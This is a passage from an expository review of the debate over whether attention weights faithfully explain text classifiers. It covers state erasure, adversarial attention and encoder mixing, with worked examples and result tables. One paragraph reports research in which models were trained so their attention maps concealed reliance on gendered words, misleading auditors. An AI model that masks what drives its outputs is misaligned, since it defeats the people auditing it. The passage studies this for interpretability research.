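Jain and Wallace's measurements are still evidence that attention weights differ from input influence, but weaker evidence than they first seemed. Redundancy and the unnatural texts left by deleting words may both have lowered the correlations between attention and leave-one-out, but gradients gave a similar result, and so did five later measures on film reviews. The contrast between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder is also somewhat weaker evidence than it seemed, because deletion may be a fairer test of the averaging encoder. That encoder ignores word order, so removing a word can't change how it processes the neighboring words.

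A low τ does not establish the broader claim that attention weights are unfaithful. In BiLSTMs, heavily attended words were more useful to the model than random ones on every dataset Madsen and colleagues tried. They were often more useful than words chosen by gradients, too, so gradients are not always the safer choice. For transformers, the agreement figures support neither side.

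## Removing encoder states instead of words

Leave-one-out reruns both the encoder and the attention layer, so either could cause a disagreement between its results and the original attention weights. State erasure keeps the text and encoder states fixed, so it tests only the attention layer. It sets the weights of chosen states to zero, rescales the other weights to sum to one, and recomputes only the classifier's output.

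### Erasing a state and deleting its word

In the earlier three-token example, the states were −1.536, −1.02 and −0.78, and their weights were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. Deleting the first token and rescaling the weights raises the output from −0.825 to +0.505. Erasing only the first token's state gives the other two states rescaled weights of 0.0625 and 0.9375, and the output becomes −0.795. The output stays negative because the second state still contains 80% of the first token's input of −2, and the third state contains 64% of it.

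The earlier formula for deleting a token from a model without mixing gives the effect of erasing state $i$ with any encoder, because the remaining states never change. The context vector moves by

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - h_i)$$

If every state favors the same class by itself, so does every weighted average of them, and the decision stays the same under any erasure that leaves at least one state. This is the case in the example, where all three states are negative. States agree with one another much more on some tasks than on others. On a scale where 0.5 is undecided, the single-state predictions in Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary BiLSTMs averaged 0.81 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.71 on SST, but only 0.57 on the long summaries in the Anemia task.

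### Serrano and Smith's models

Serrano and Smith used state erasure on classifiers for four datasets, all with more than two classes:

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 topics | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | 10 ratings | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon | 5 ratings | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | 5 ratings | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

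Serrano and Smith trained two kinds of model on each dataset. The hierarchical models follow the design of Yang and colleagues, in which one attention layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector and a second combines the sentences. The flat models have a single attention layer over all the words. They tested only the last attention layer, so they erased sentence states in the hierarchical models and word states in the flat ones. All the models use additive attention.

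They built three versions of each kind of model. The first has a recurrent encoder that runs over the whole sequence in both directions. The second has a convolutional encoder, which computes each state from a short window, here two neighbors on each side. The third has no encoder, so the attention layer receives the vectors without added context. Two kinds of model, three versions and four datasets make 24 models, 16 of them with an encoder.

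For each text, Serrano and Smith ran the classification layer once with the original attention weights and again after erasure. They rescaled the remaining weights because the context vector would otherwise shrink toward zero, and the classifier had not been trained on such inputs. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. They also checked whether the decision flipped, meaning that a different class became the most probable. They describe the test as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet, since it leaves out everything before the attention layer.

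### Erasing one state

Erasing the state with the highest attention weight usually changed the output distribution more than erasing another state chosen at random. In most of the exceptions, the two states had nearly equal weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost the same effect.

Erasing a single sentence rarely changed the predicted class in the hierarchical recurrent models. Erasing the most-attended sentence changed it for 9.2% of texts in Yahoo Answers, 14.4% in IMDB, 10.3% in Amazon and 10.4% in Yelp, while erasing a random other sentence changed it for 1.8% to 5.4%, depending on the dataset. In 7.6% of Amazon texts, only erasing the most-attended sentence changed the class, and in 2.7%, only erasing the random one did. Serrano and Smith found the low rates surprising for models that typically divide their attention among ten or fewer sentences.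 They suspect the rates are low because texts often repeat the relevant information, as when several sentences of a question show that it is about sports.

The higher rate for the most-attended state is weak evidence that attention identifies what matters, because the erasure formula multiplies a state's effect by its weight. *CVTA* (2026) has the same problem. In its model, which predicts irregular time series, erasing the three most-attended variables raises the mean squared prediction error by 0.0417, while erasing the three least-attended ones has almost no effect. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful, but variables with almost no weight can hardly affect a weighted average, so this result is not enough to show that the ranking is informative.

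### Erasing states until the decision flips

A harder test is whether the top of the ranking contains the states that the decision depends on. Serrano and Smith erased states from the top down until the decision flipped. If another ranking flips it after fewer erasures, the first one missed a smaller sufficient set. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of all, but finding it would mean trying every subset of the states. They compared four rankings instead:

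- **Random:** any order.
- **Attention:** the states with the largest weights first.
- **Gradient:** the states whose weights would most increase the winning class's probability if they rose slightly.
- **Gradient times attention:** that gradient multiplied by the weight.

For a linear classifier, the gradient works out as

$$\frac{\partial p_w}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_w\Big(\theta_w \cdot h_i - \sum_k p_k\,\theta_k \cdot h_i\Big)$$

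where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, $\theta_k$ is its vector in the classifier, and $w$ is the winning class. The bracket measures how much more the state supports the winning class than the average class, weighted by probability. Multiplying the gradient by $\alpha_i$ estimates how much probability the winning class loses when the state's weight goes to zero, before rescaling.

Attention weights don't show which class a state supports. Suppose three states have values −0.5, 1 and −0.2 and weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The output is 0.13, so the decision is positive. Erasing states in order of attention removes the first state first. That state opposed the decision, so the output rises to 0.76 after the remaining weights are renormalized. The output becomes negative only when the second state is erased too. Erasing states in order of gradient removes the second state first, which flips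 the decision immediately.

Erasing in order of attention often flipped decisions with fewer erasures than erasing at random, but in many models with encoders it needed many more than either gradient-based ranking. In 10 of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which it needed fewer erasures than attention were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those on which it needed more. Ranking by gradient times attention usually needed slightly fewer erasures than ranking by gradient alone.

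The gradient ranking does better mainly when several states are erased together. Serrano and Smith's tables show that the state with the highest gradient flipped the decision less often than the most-attended state in 10 of the 24 models. (Their text gives 14, which is the number of models where the highest-gradient state flipped it more often.) Erasing a single state does little if its attention weight is tiny, even if the state strongly supports the winning class. But erasing several states in gradient order removes much of the support for that class, while erasing them in attention order may also remove states that oppose it.

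The design of this comparison favors gradients, because the researchers calculated them for the winning class and the test measures how soon that class loses. Attention might still identify the states with the largest effect in any direction. Meister and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They ignored the direction of the change, and attention in their BiLSTMs ranked single states fairly well. The 1.6-to-1 result therefore shows that attention is a poor guide to which states keep a decision in place, but not that it ranks states badly in general.

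Under every ranking, it took a surprisingly large number of erasures to change the model's decision, especially in the flat recurrent models. For some combinations of model, dataset and ranking, at least half of the texts kept their class until all or nearly all of the states were erased. Softmax usually gives most of the weight to a few words, so a heatmap of such a text would make the decision seem to depend on those words, although it could stay the same without any of the highlighted states.

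The true extent may be greater, because Serrano and Smith excluded texts in which erasing states never changed the decision. If the decision stayed the same until one state was left, they replaced the context vector with zeros. The excluded texts kept their class even then, because the classifier happens to assign that class to the zero vector.

### How the encoder's reach changes the result

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder spreads information from a few informative words over many states. If so, decisions should flip after fewer states are removed when each state covers less context.

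Flat models with a convolutional encoder needed a much smaller share of their states erased to flip a decision than those with a recurrent encoder, and flat models without an encoder needed an even smaller share. For the latter, only 0.5% to 12.4% of Amazon texts, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their states erased.

The single-state results show the same trend. The table gives the percentage of texts in which erasing one state flipped a flat model's decision, for four ways of choosing the state.

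| Encoder | State chosen by | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Recurrent | Gradient | 7.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Recurrent | Gradient × attention | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Recurrent | Random | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Convolutional | Attention | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Convolutional | Gradient | 13.6 | 17.0 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
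| Convolutional | Gradient × attention | 20.4 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 21.7 |
| Convolutional | Random | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| None | Attention | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| None | Gradient | 4.8 | 11.4 | 19.9 | 7.4 |
| None | Gradient × attention | 21.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 28.6 |
| None | Random | 1.8 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Gradient times attention gives the best lower bound on how often a single state is decisive. By this measure, decisive states become more common on every dataset as the encoder's context narrows. On Amazon, the share is more than three times as high with the convolutional encoder as with the recurrent one.

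When states are ranked by attention alone, the trend holds on three datasets but not on Yahoo Answers, where removing the top-ranked state flipped fewer decisions without an encoder (6.5%) than with the recurrent one (9.3%). Serrano and Smith suggest that topic words such as "basketball" indicate the class so clearly that removing one hardly matters. That can't be the whole explanation, because ranking by gradient times attention found a decisive word in 21.2% of the same texts, and attention often gave its largest weight to a different word.

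Attention did much better relative to gradients in models without an encoder. In the flat versions of these models, removing the most-attended state flipped more decisions than removing the state with the highest gradient on all four datasets. When Serrano and Smith erased states in sequence, attention generally did as well as gradients or better in models without an encoder, although gradient times attention often needed fewer erasures than either. The test's bias toward gradients is the same for every encoder, so it can't explain why attention did better.

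The difference between the recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical models. Serrano and Smith attribute this to the short sequences. An Amazon review averages 4.3 sentences, so a window with two neighbors on each side often covers the whole review. Removing the encoder had a larger effect. The share of texts whose classification flipped when the most-attended sentence was erased rose from 10.3% to 39.6% on Amazon and from 14.4% to 41.4% on IMDB.

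### Spread-out information or fragile decisions

This evidence for spread-out information is more direct than the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their averaging encoder. A low correlation can come from the arbitrary order of unimportant words or from faults in the importance measure. But if a classifier keeps its decision after losing most of its states, the remaining states must be enough to produce that decision, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any importance measure. The remaining states could also be enough because the text is repetitive, but the comparison between encoders addresses this because all three process the same texts.

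Fragile decisions are harder to rule out as an explanation. The flat models without an encoder were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, and a less certain model's decisions may flip more easily. Erasing random states also flipped decisions about three to five times as often without an encoder. Serrano and Smith interpret this difference as a sign of more brittle decisions, particularly on Amazon. Less overlap between states would also make random erasures flip more decisions, because the remaining states would no longer make up for the lost one.

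The convolutional models are a better comparison because their accuracy is closer to that of the recurrent models. On IMDB, the flat convolutional model reached 48.2% accuracy and the recurrent one 49.1%. But when states were chosen by gradient times attention, 27.2% of texts had a decisive state in the convolutional model, compared with 18.5% in the recurrent one. Lower accuracy probably does not account for all of that difference. Comparing texts on which both models were equally confident would help explain more of it.

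### What state erasure cannot show about words

State erasure can show that many states support a decision, but not which words their information came from. In the three-token example, the same states and weights could come from three separate negative words, and the erasure results would be identical. Deleting the first word would distinguish the two cases.

Attention can rank encoder states almost perfectly by their influence but rank words poorly. When Meister and colleagues used sparsemax in their BiLSTMs, the mean τ between attention and the effect of leaving out states was 0.98 or 0.99 on all three datasets. For leaving out words, it was 0.25 on IMDB, 0.23 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.34 on SST. These models would have done very well on a test that removed only states, although part of that agreement is automatic, because removing a state with zero weight has no effect.

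In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) ran the decision-flip test on words, deleting tokens from the text in ranked order on five of Jain and Wallace's datasets. When they ranked tokens by attention, they had to delete an average of 56% of the tokens to flip the decision with a BiLSTM, 45% with a convolutional encoder and 41% with an encoder that processes each word separately. Ranking by the gradient of the attention weights reduced these figures to 44%, 30% and 21%. So when the encoder mixes less context, decisions depend on fewer words as well as fewer states.

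Attention did worse than gradients in this study, even without mixing. The difference between words and states can't be the reason, because without mixing, deleting a word has the same effect as erasing its state. The type of attention may be part of the reason, since Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged their results over additive and dot-product attention. Across all encoders, the attention ranking needed 60% of the tokens with dot-product attention and 44% with additive attention. Serrano and Smith used only additive attention, so their finding that attention does about as well as gradients without an encoder may not extend to other types.

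### Limits of the decision-flip test

Decision flips are informative in classification because a model with five or ten classes does not change its decision easily. In translation or language modeling, with thousands of possible next words, almost any erasure might change the most probable one. Serrano and Smith say that such tasks would need a different threshold for a meaningful change. The criterion also depends only on which class is most probable, so erasing a state can double the probability of the second-ranked class without counting as a flip.

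Even among tasks with a fixed set of answers, the number of erasures needed to flip a decision depends on what the task requires. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) ran the test on ordinary LSTMs and on modified ones, whose decisions flipped much sooner. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM's decision flipped quickly, because the model attended to the answer word and could no longer give the answer without that word's state. In paraphrase recognition, decisions flipped late, which the researchers attribute to the need to read the whole sentence. A late flip may therefore mean that the decision depends on many words, even if the encoder spreads little information between them.

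Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, so their results do not cover the word-level attention inside the hierarchical models or the many attention layers of a transformer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the debate has been about encoder models used for classification. Its own experiments intervene on attention in language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. They first check that 16–24% of the attention has moved, then test whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

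## Why changing the attention weights often leaves the prediction unchanged

Jain and Wallace also kept the encoder states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They could often rearrange the weights drastically without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this part of the paper more than to any other. Much of the effect arises because the weighted average of similar vectors changes little when the weights change.

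### What the states have in common

Write each state as a part that all the states of a text share, plus a deviation:

$$h_i = m + d_i$$

The shared part $m$ can be the mean of the states. Because attention weights sum to one, the context vector is $m + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i$. Replacing the weights $\alpha$ with other weights $\alpha'$ leaves $m$ in place and changes the context vector only by

$$c' - c = \sum_i (\alpha'_i - \alpha_i)\,d_i$$

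Suppose a text has two states, $h_1 = (1,\ 0.1)$ and $h_2 = (1,\ -0.1)$, and the classifier's vector is $\theta = (2,\ 1)$. The states share the part $(1,\ 0)$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the context vector is $(1,\ 0.08)$, the score is 2.08 and the probability is 0.889. Swapping the weights gives $(1,\ -0.08)$, a score of 1.92 and a probability of 0.872. Any attention weights would give a probability between 0.870 and 0.891, because the shared part always adds 2 to the score and the rest changes it by at most 0.1. A heatmap would still shade one word nine times as strongly as the other. If the states' second entries were 2 and −2, the same swap would lower the probability from 0.973 to 0.599.

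Mohankumar and colleagues make the same point geometrically. A weighted average of the states lies inside the cone that the states span, so if the cone is narrow, very different weights produce nearly the same context vector. They found that LSTM states tend to point in similar directions.

Similar states are not strictly necessary, because the classifier uses only the value $\theta \cdot h_i$ of each state. The states $(0,\ 2)$ and $(1,\ 0)$ are at right angles, but both have the value 2 for this classifier, so every weighting gives a score of 2. In general, the score can move by at most

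$$|\theta \cdot (c' - c)| \le \mathrm{TVD}(\alpha, \alpha')\,\big(\max_i \theta \cdot h_i - \min_i \theta \cdot h_i\big)$$

In the first example, the swap has a total variation distance of 0.8 and the values are 0.2 apart, and multiplying the two gives exactly the change of 0.16.

A word can have a large influence through the shared part, and changing the weights will not reveal that influence. In the earlier three-token example, changing the weights from (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) to (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) moves the output from −0.825 to −1.475. No weights could make the output positive, but deleting the first token does.

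### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In the simpler of their two interventions, Jain and Wallace kept a text's encoder states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights across positions, and ran the classifier on the new weighted average. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. For the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. Shuffling nearly equal weights would barely change the output of any model, so the informative texts are those in which one weight dominates. For many of those texts, the output also barely changed.

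A random shuffle might miss the most extreme alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two, $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha + \alpha')/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

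The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37.

For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for several sets of attention weights at once. The search rewarded divergence from the original weights and, to a lesser extent, between the sets, and it penalized any change in the output beyond a tolerance. The tolerance was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes to many possible answers can add up. They then recorded the largest divergence from the original weights among the sets that stayed within the tolerance.

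For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and alternative attention weights was close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, an alternative set of weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and produced the same prediction of 0.01. Such alternatives were only slightly harder to find when one original weight was dominant. Jain and Wallace conclude that a heatmap is misleading if a very different one produces the same output, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be primarily responsible for it.

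Judging by the algebra, alternative weights that give the same prediction should be common in long texts. Suppose the original weights are concentrated on a few states and the score is 4.6. If two of the other states have the values 5 and 3, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on them reproduce the score exactly. The search needs only one unused state with a value above the score and one with a value below it.

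A fixed tolerance also makes confident predictions easier to match. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search could raise the film review's score of about −4.6 by 0.7 or lower it without limit. If the prediction were 0.5, the score could move by only 0.04 in either direction. Some of the freedom Jain and Wallace found to change the attention weights therefore comes from the sigmoid rather than the attention layer.

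The Diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output. Jain and Wallace again suggest that this is because a few words indicate the disease almost with certainty.

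This fits the algebra, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. If one state has the value 6 and no other state exceeds 1, that state must receive at least 72% of the attention for the score to reach 4.6. A negative prediction doesn't depend on any particular evidence, so many states can support it equally well. The explanation also requires that the encoder not spread information about the decisive word across the states of the whole summary, which is plausible for such long documents.

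### Tasks with a question or a second sentence

Changing the weights affects predictions much more when the weights depend on a second text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* reports the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the weights were shuffled or made equal. The weights were made equal either from the start of training or only at test time, in a model trained with ordinary attention.

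| Task | Accuracy with learned weights | Shuffled at test time | Equal at test time only | Equal in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −7.8 | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |

The paper attributes this to attention over a single text acting as a gate, since each state's score depends only on that state. It argues that these weights don't reflect the model's reasoning, though weights computed from two texts can. But a gate can also determine the prediction, so calling the weights a gate doesn't explain why changing them has little effect.

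The design of the two-text models offers a simpler explanation for the large drops. In the paper's equations, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text's states, so the second text can affect the answer only through the attention weights. Replacing the weights with equal ones therefore leaves the classifier with no information about the second text. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would give. The weights matter to these models, but this result alone doesn't show that they rank the words of the first text correctly.

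In the two columns for equal weights, an IMDB model that had equal weights throughout training lost only 0.8 points, while an ordinary model given them at test time lost 6.3. Attention is barely necessary for this task, but a model trained with it comes to depend somewhat on its own weights.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter make two objections to the altered weights. One is that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. In a review classifier, one formula scores every state, and training fits its parameters together with the encoder and the classifier. Jain and Wallace bypassed this formula and chose new weights separately for each text, so for a review of 179 words they could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this shows only that alternative weights exist for each text, not that any trained model would produce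 them.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. Ju and colleagues went further in 2021, writing that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model", according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues.

Changing the attention weights while keeping the trained encoder states and classifier correctly measures how much the classifier's output depends on those weights. It doesn't measure which other weights the model could have learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right to require a trained alternative for that.

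"Attention is not not Explanation" also objects that attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, not the only one. The final layer can produce the same output from many sets of attention weights, but the model still used one particular set, and the existence of others doesn't make that set false or meaningless.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own, using the binary classification tasks and the same BiLSTM design. In their conference slides, they connect the tests to three conditions for attention to be a faithful explanation: the model must need attention to perform well, attention must be hard to manipulate, and the weights must remain useful without context.

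### Equal weights and new random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the BiLSTM with equal weights on all states to test whether the tasks need attention. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

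Attention makes almost no difference on the last three datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news datasets but kept SST as a borderline case. They argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so changing weights that were never useful can't count against attention in general. The result is still a problem for someone reading a heatmap from one of these models, because the heatmap doesn't show that the model could have done without attention.

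Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training, to see how much the attention weights vary without any attempt to manipulate them. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, the attention weights for texts without the diagnosis already varied rather arbitrarily between seeds, so Wiegreffe and Pinter find it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could alter them.

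This baseline is useful, but it doesn't validate the heatmaps of those texts. If retraining the same design with a different seed moves the shading to other words, the shading is weak evidence of which words a negative prediction requires. It could still be accurate for each model separately, because each seed produces a different encoder, and the same word may then contribute through different states.

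### Reusing the weights in a model without context

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. They gave this model fixed attention weights from outside the model during both training and testing. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should help even a model that doesn't use a word's neighbors. The table gives the model's F1 scores with three sources of weights.

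| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The word-by-word model did best with the BiLSTM's weights on all four datasets, better even than with weights it learned itself. The margin was small on SST and large on Diabetes. On IMDB, the word-by-word model with the BiLSTM's weights also did better than the BiLSTM with equal weights (0.879). Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and contain a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

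Even useful attention weights can be a poor measure of how much each word influences the output of the BiLSTM that produced them. Suppose a text contains the words "great", "fun" and "the", with input values of 1, 1 and 0, and the encoder mixes them so that each of the three states is their sum, 2. The attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The output is the weighted average of the states, so it is 2 whatever the weights are. Setting either "great" or "fun" to zero lowers the output by 1, so the two words have equal influence. But in the heatmap, "great" has eight times the weight of "fun", and "fun" has the same weight as "the", which has no influence.

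Now put the same weights into a model without mixing. Its output is $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$, compared with 0.67 for equal weights, so the borrowed weights strengthen the evidence by directing the average away from "the". They are a good guide for this model and a poor account of the other one. (With complete mixing, training would have no reason to learn any particular weights. A real BiLSTM mixes incompletely, which leaves some incentive to prefer the states of informative words.)

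The borrowed weights may also help because the BiLSTM computes them after reading the whole text, so they can bring context into a model that otherwise has none. For example, a BiLSTM could give "good" a low weight after "not". In an extreme case, the weights could encode the BiLSTM's prediction, as they did when Bai and colleagues added the tokens "A" to "D" to every review. The test doesn't separate the effect of this added information from the effect of selecting informative words.

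*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* similarly concludes that the result weakens the claim that attention is not explanation but does not suggest that attention is explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) themselves warn in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* that heatmaps over words can mislead because of context mixing.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

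The last test addresses the objection that Jain and Wallace never produced a model with the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of an ordinary model while moving its attention away from that model's. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the ordinary model, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. The adversary has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts.

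Such models exist for all four datasets. Among those with an average divergence of at least 0.4, the best matched the ordinary models' F1 scores to within about 0.01, and their predictions differed from the ordinary models' by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. The next table shows the results with more pressure on the weights ($\lambda = 0.001$). Its last column gives the word-by-word model's F1 score when it used the adversary's weights.

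| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM, F1 | Adversary, F1 | Change in prediction (TVD) | Change in attention (JSD) | Word-by-word model with adversary's weights, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.030 | 0.576 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.038 | 0.623 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say Jain and Wallace's account of how easy is "a considerable exaggeration". The separate search for each text had changed the attention weights by a similar amount while changing the predictions much less than the trained adversary did. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", that search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several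 words more than 0.1 each. Changing the attention altered the predictions most for patients with diabetes, which is consistent with a few words deciding those predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also use the last column to argue that the adversary's weights are not as good an explanation as the original weights. On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights were worse guides than equal weights. Anemia is an outlier, which they attribute partly to its many positive examples and partly to the adversary's attention having stayed closer to the original.

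The same figures are also direct evidence that a trained BiLSTM can rely on words that get little attention weight. On IMDB, the adversary classified reviews as well as the ordinary model, with an F1 score of 0.905, but its weights reduced the word-by-word model's score to 0.700. The adversary's encoder must have carried information about the informative words into states at other positions. The adversary was trained with a special objective, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

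*Revisiting Attention Weights* also trained adversaries and measured how much information each state carried about the output. The heavily weighted states were still the most informative. This could be because the encoder learns to put the information wherever the attention goes. If so, the weights still indicate which states are informative, but their relation to the words changes.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training on their own models but draw few conclusions from it. They argue that an adversary that has to copy another model's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns and so attend to similar words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are consistent with this, since the divergence stayed between 0.04 and 0.10 when they set $\lambda$ to zero and trained only for imitation. Training on the correct labels instead might therefore produce more varied attention. Tutek and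 Šnajder add that a high divergence could mean that an explanation is misleading or that it is another reasonable one, and that nobody can tell which without knowing the reasonable explanations for each text.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models so that the heatmap doesn't reveal certain words the models use. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Pruthi and colleagues, who used gender-biased datasets in which the predictions relied heavily on words such as pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues penalized attention to those words during training. The models still used the words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, which led people to believe the models were unbiased. The study meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's demand for a trained model, and it shows why the dispute matters to anyone who audits a classifier by its heatmap.

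### Whether an explanation must be unique

Jain and Wallace assume that a prediction shouldn't have very different faithful explanations. But they recognize that a text may contain several reasons, each sufficient for the prediction, so a heatmap could show one accurately and leave out the rest. They would prefer a model to highlight all the reasons but accept that other people may be satisfied with one.

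Wiegreffe and Pinter see no reason for an attention heatmap to be unique if it only has to be a plausible explanation. If it has to be faithful, they consider uniqueness a well-defined requirement and the search for alternative weights valuable. In their view, if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, its attention doesn't explain how it uses its input. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

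Tutek and Šnajder agree that it is not necessarily a fault if a prediction stays the same when the attention weights change, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. But they consider a model more interpretable if its predictions change easily with the weights, because fewer sets of weights are then compatible with the output.

Requiring even a faithful explanation to be unique seems too strict. If a house has two heaters and only one is on, that one is warming the house, although the other could have done it. Similarly, the terms $\alpha_i(\theta \cdot h_i)$ are what the states actually contributed to the score, even if other weights could have produced the same total. But those alternative weights do rule out the stronger reading of a heatmap, that the model needed to attend to the shaded words to reach its decision.

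Jain and Wallace showed that, for many predictions of ordinary trained classifiers, the attention weights do not measure how much each word influences the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights still pick out useful words, and that it is harder to train a model to produce extremely different weights than to adjust the weights separately for each text. Neither result measures how much the prediction depends on a word, because a word also influences the prediction through the part that the encoder states share, and changing the attention weights does not affect that part.

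## Training encoders whose states stay close to their words

If context mixing makes attention weights differ from input influence, the two should be closer in an encoder that mixes less. Comparing a BiLSTM with an encoder that doesn't mix at all is a crude test, because the second encoder also can't learn from context. Researchers have since trained recurrent encoders that still process the whole text, while pushing their states apart from one another or keeping each state close to the embedding of its own word.

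### How similar ordinary states are

Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity of the states in a text by their conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos(h_i,\ m), \qquad m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. If the states have equal lengths, conicity is the length of $m$ divided by the length of a state, so it measures the relative size of the shared part, which stays in the context vector however the attention weights change.

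Vectors with random directions have a conicity above zero because each vector contributes to the mean it is compared with. For $T$ such vectors of equal length, conicity is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.23 for the 19 tokens of an average SST sentence and 0.02 for the 1,858 tokens of a Diabetes summary. On these datasets, Mohankumar and colleagues measured 0.25 and 0.02 for random vectors, but 0.68 and 0.61 for the states of their ordinary LSTMs. Across all datasets, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for the LSTMs and from 0.02 to 0.30 for the random vectors.

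The same LSTMs put disproportionate attention on punctuation. Punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. The figures were 10.5% and 34.0% for Amazon reviews, and 11.6% and 23.0% for Quora questions. Mohankumar and colleagues suspect that the states at these marks summarize the context.

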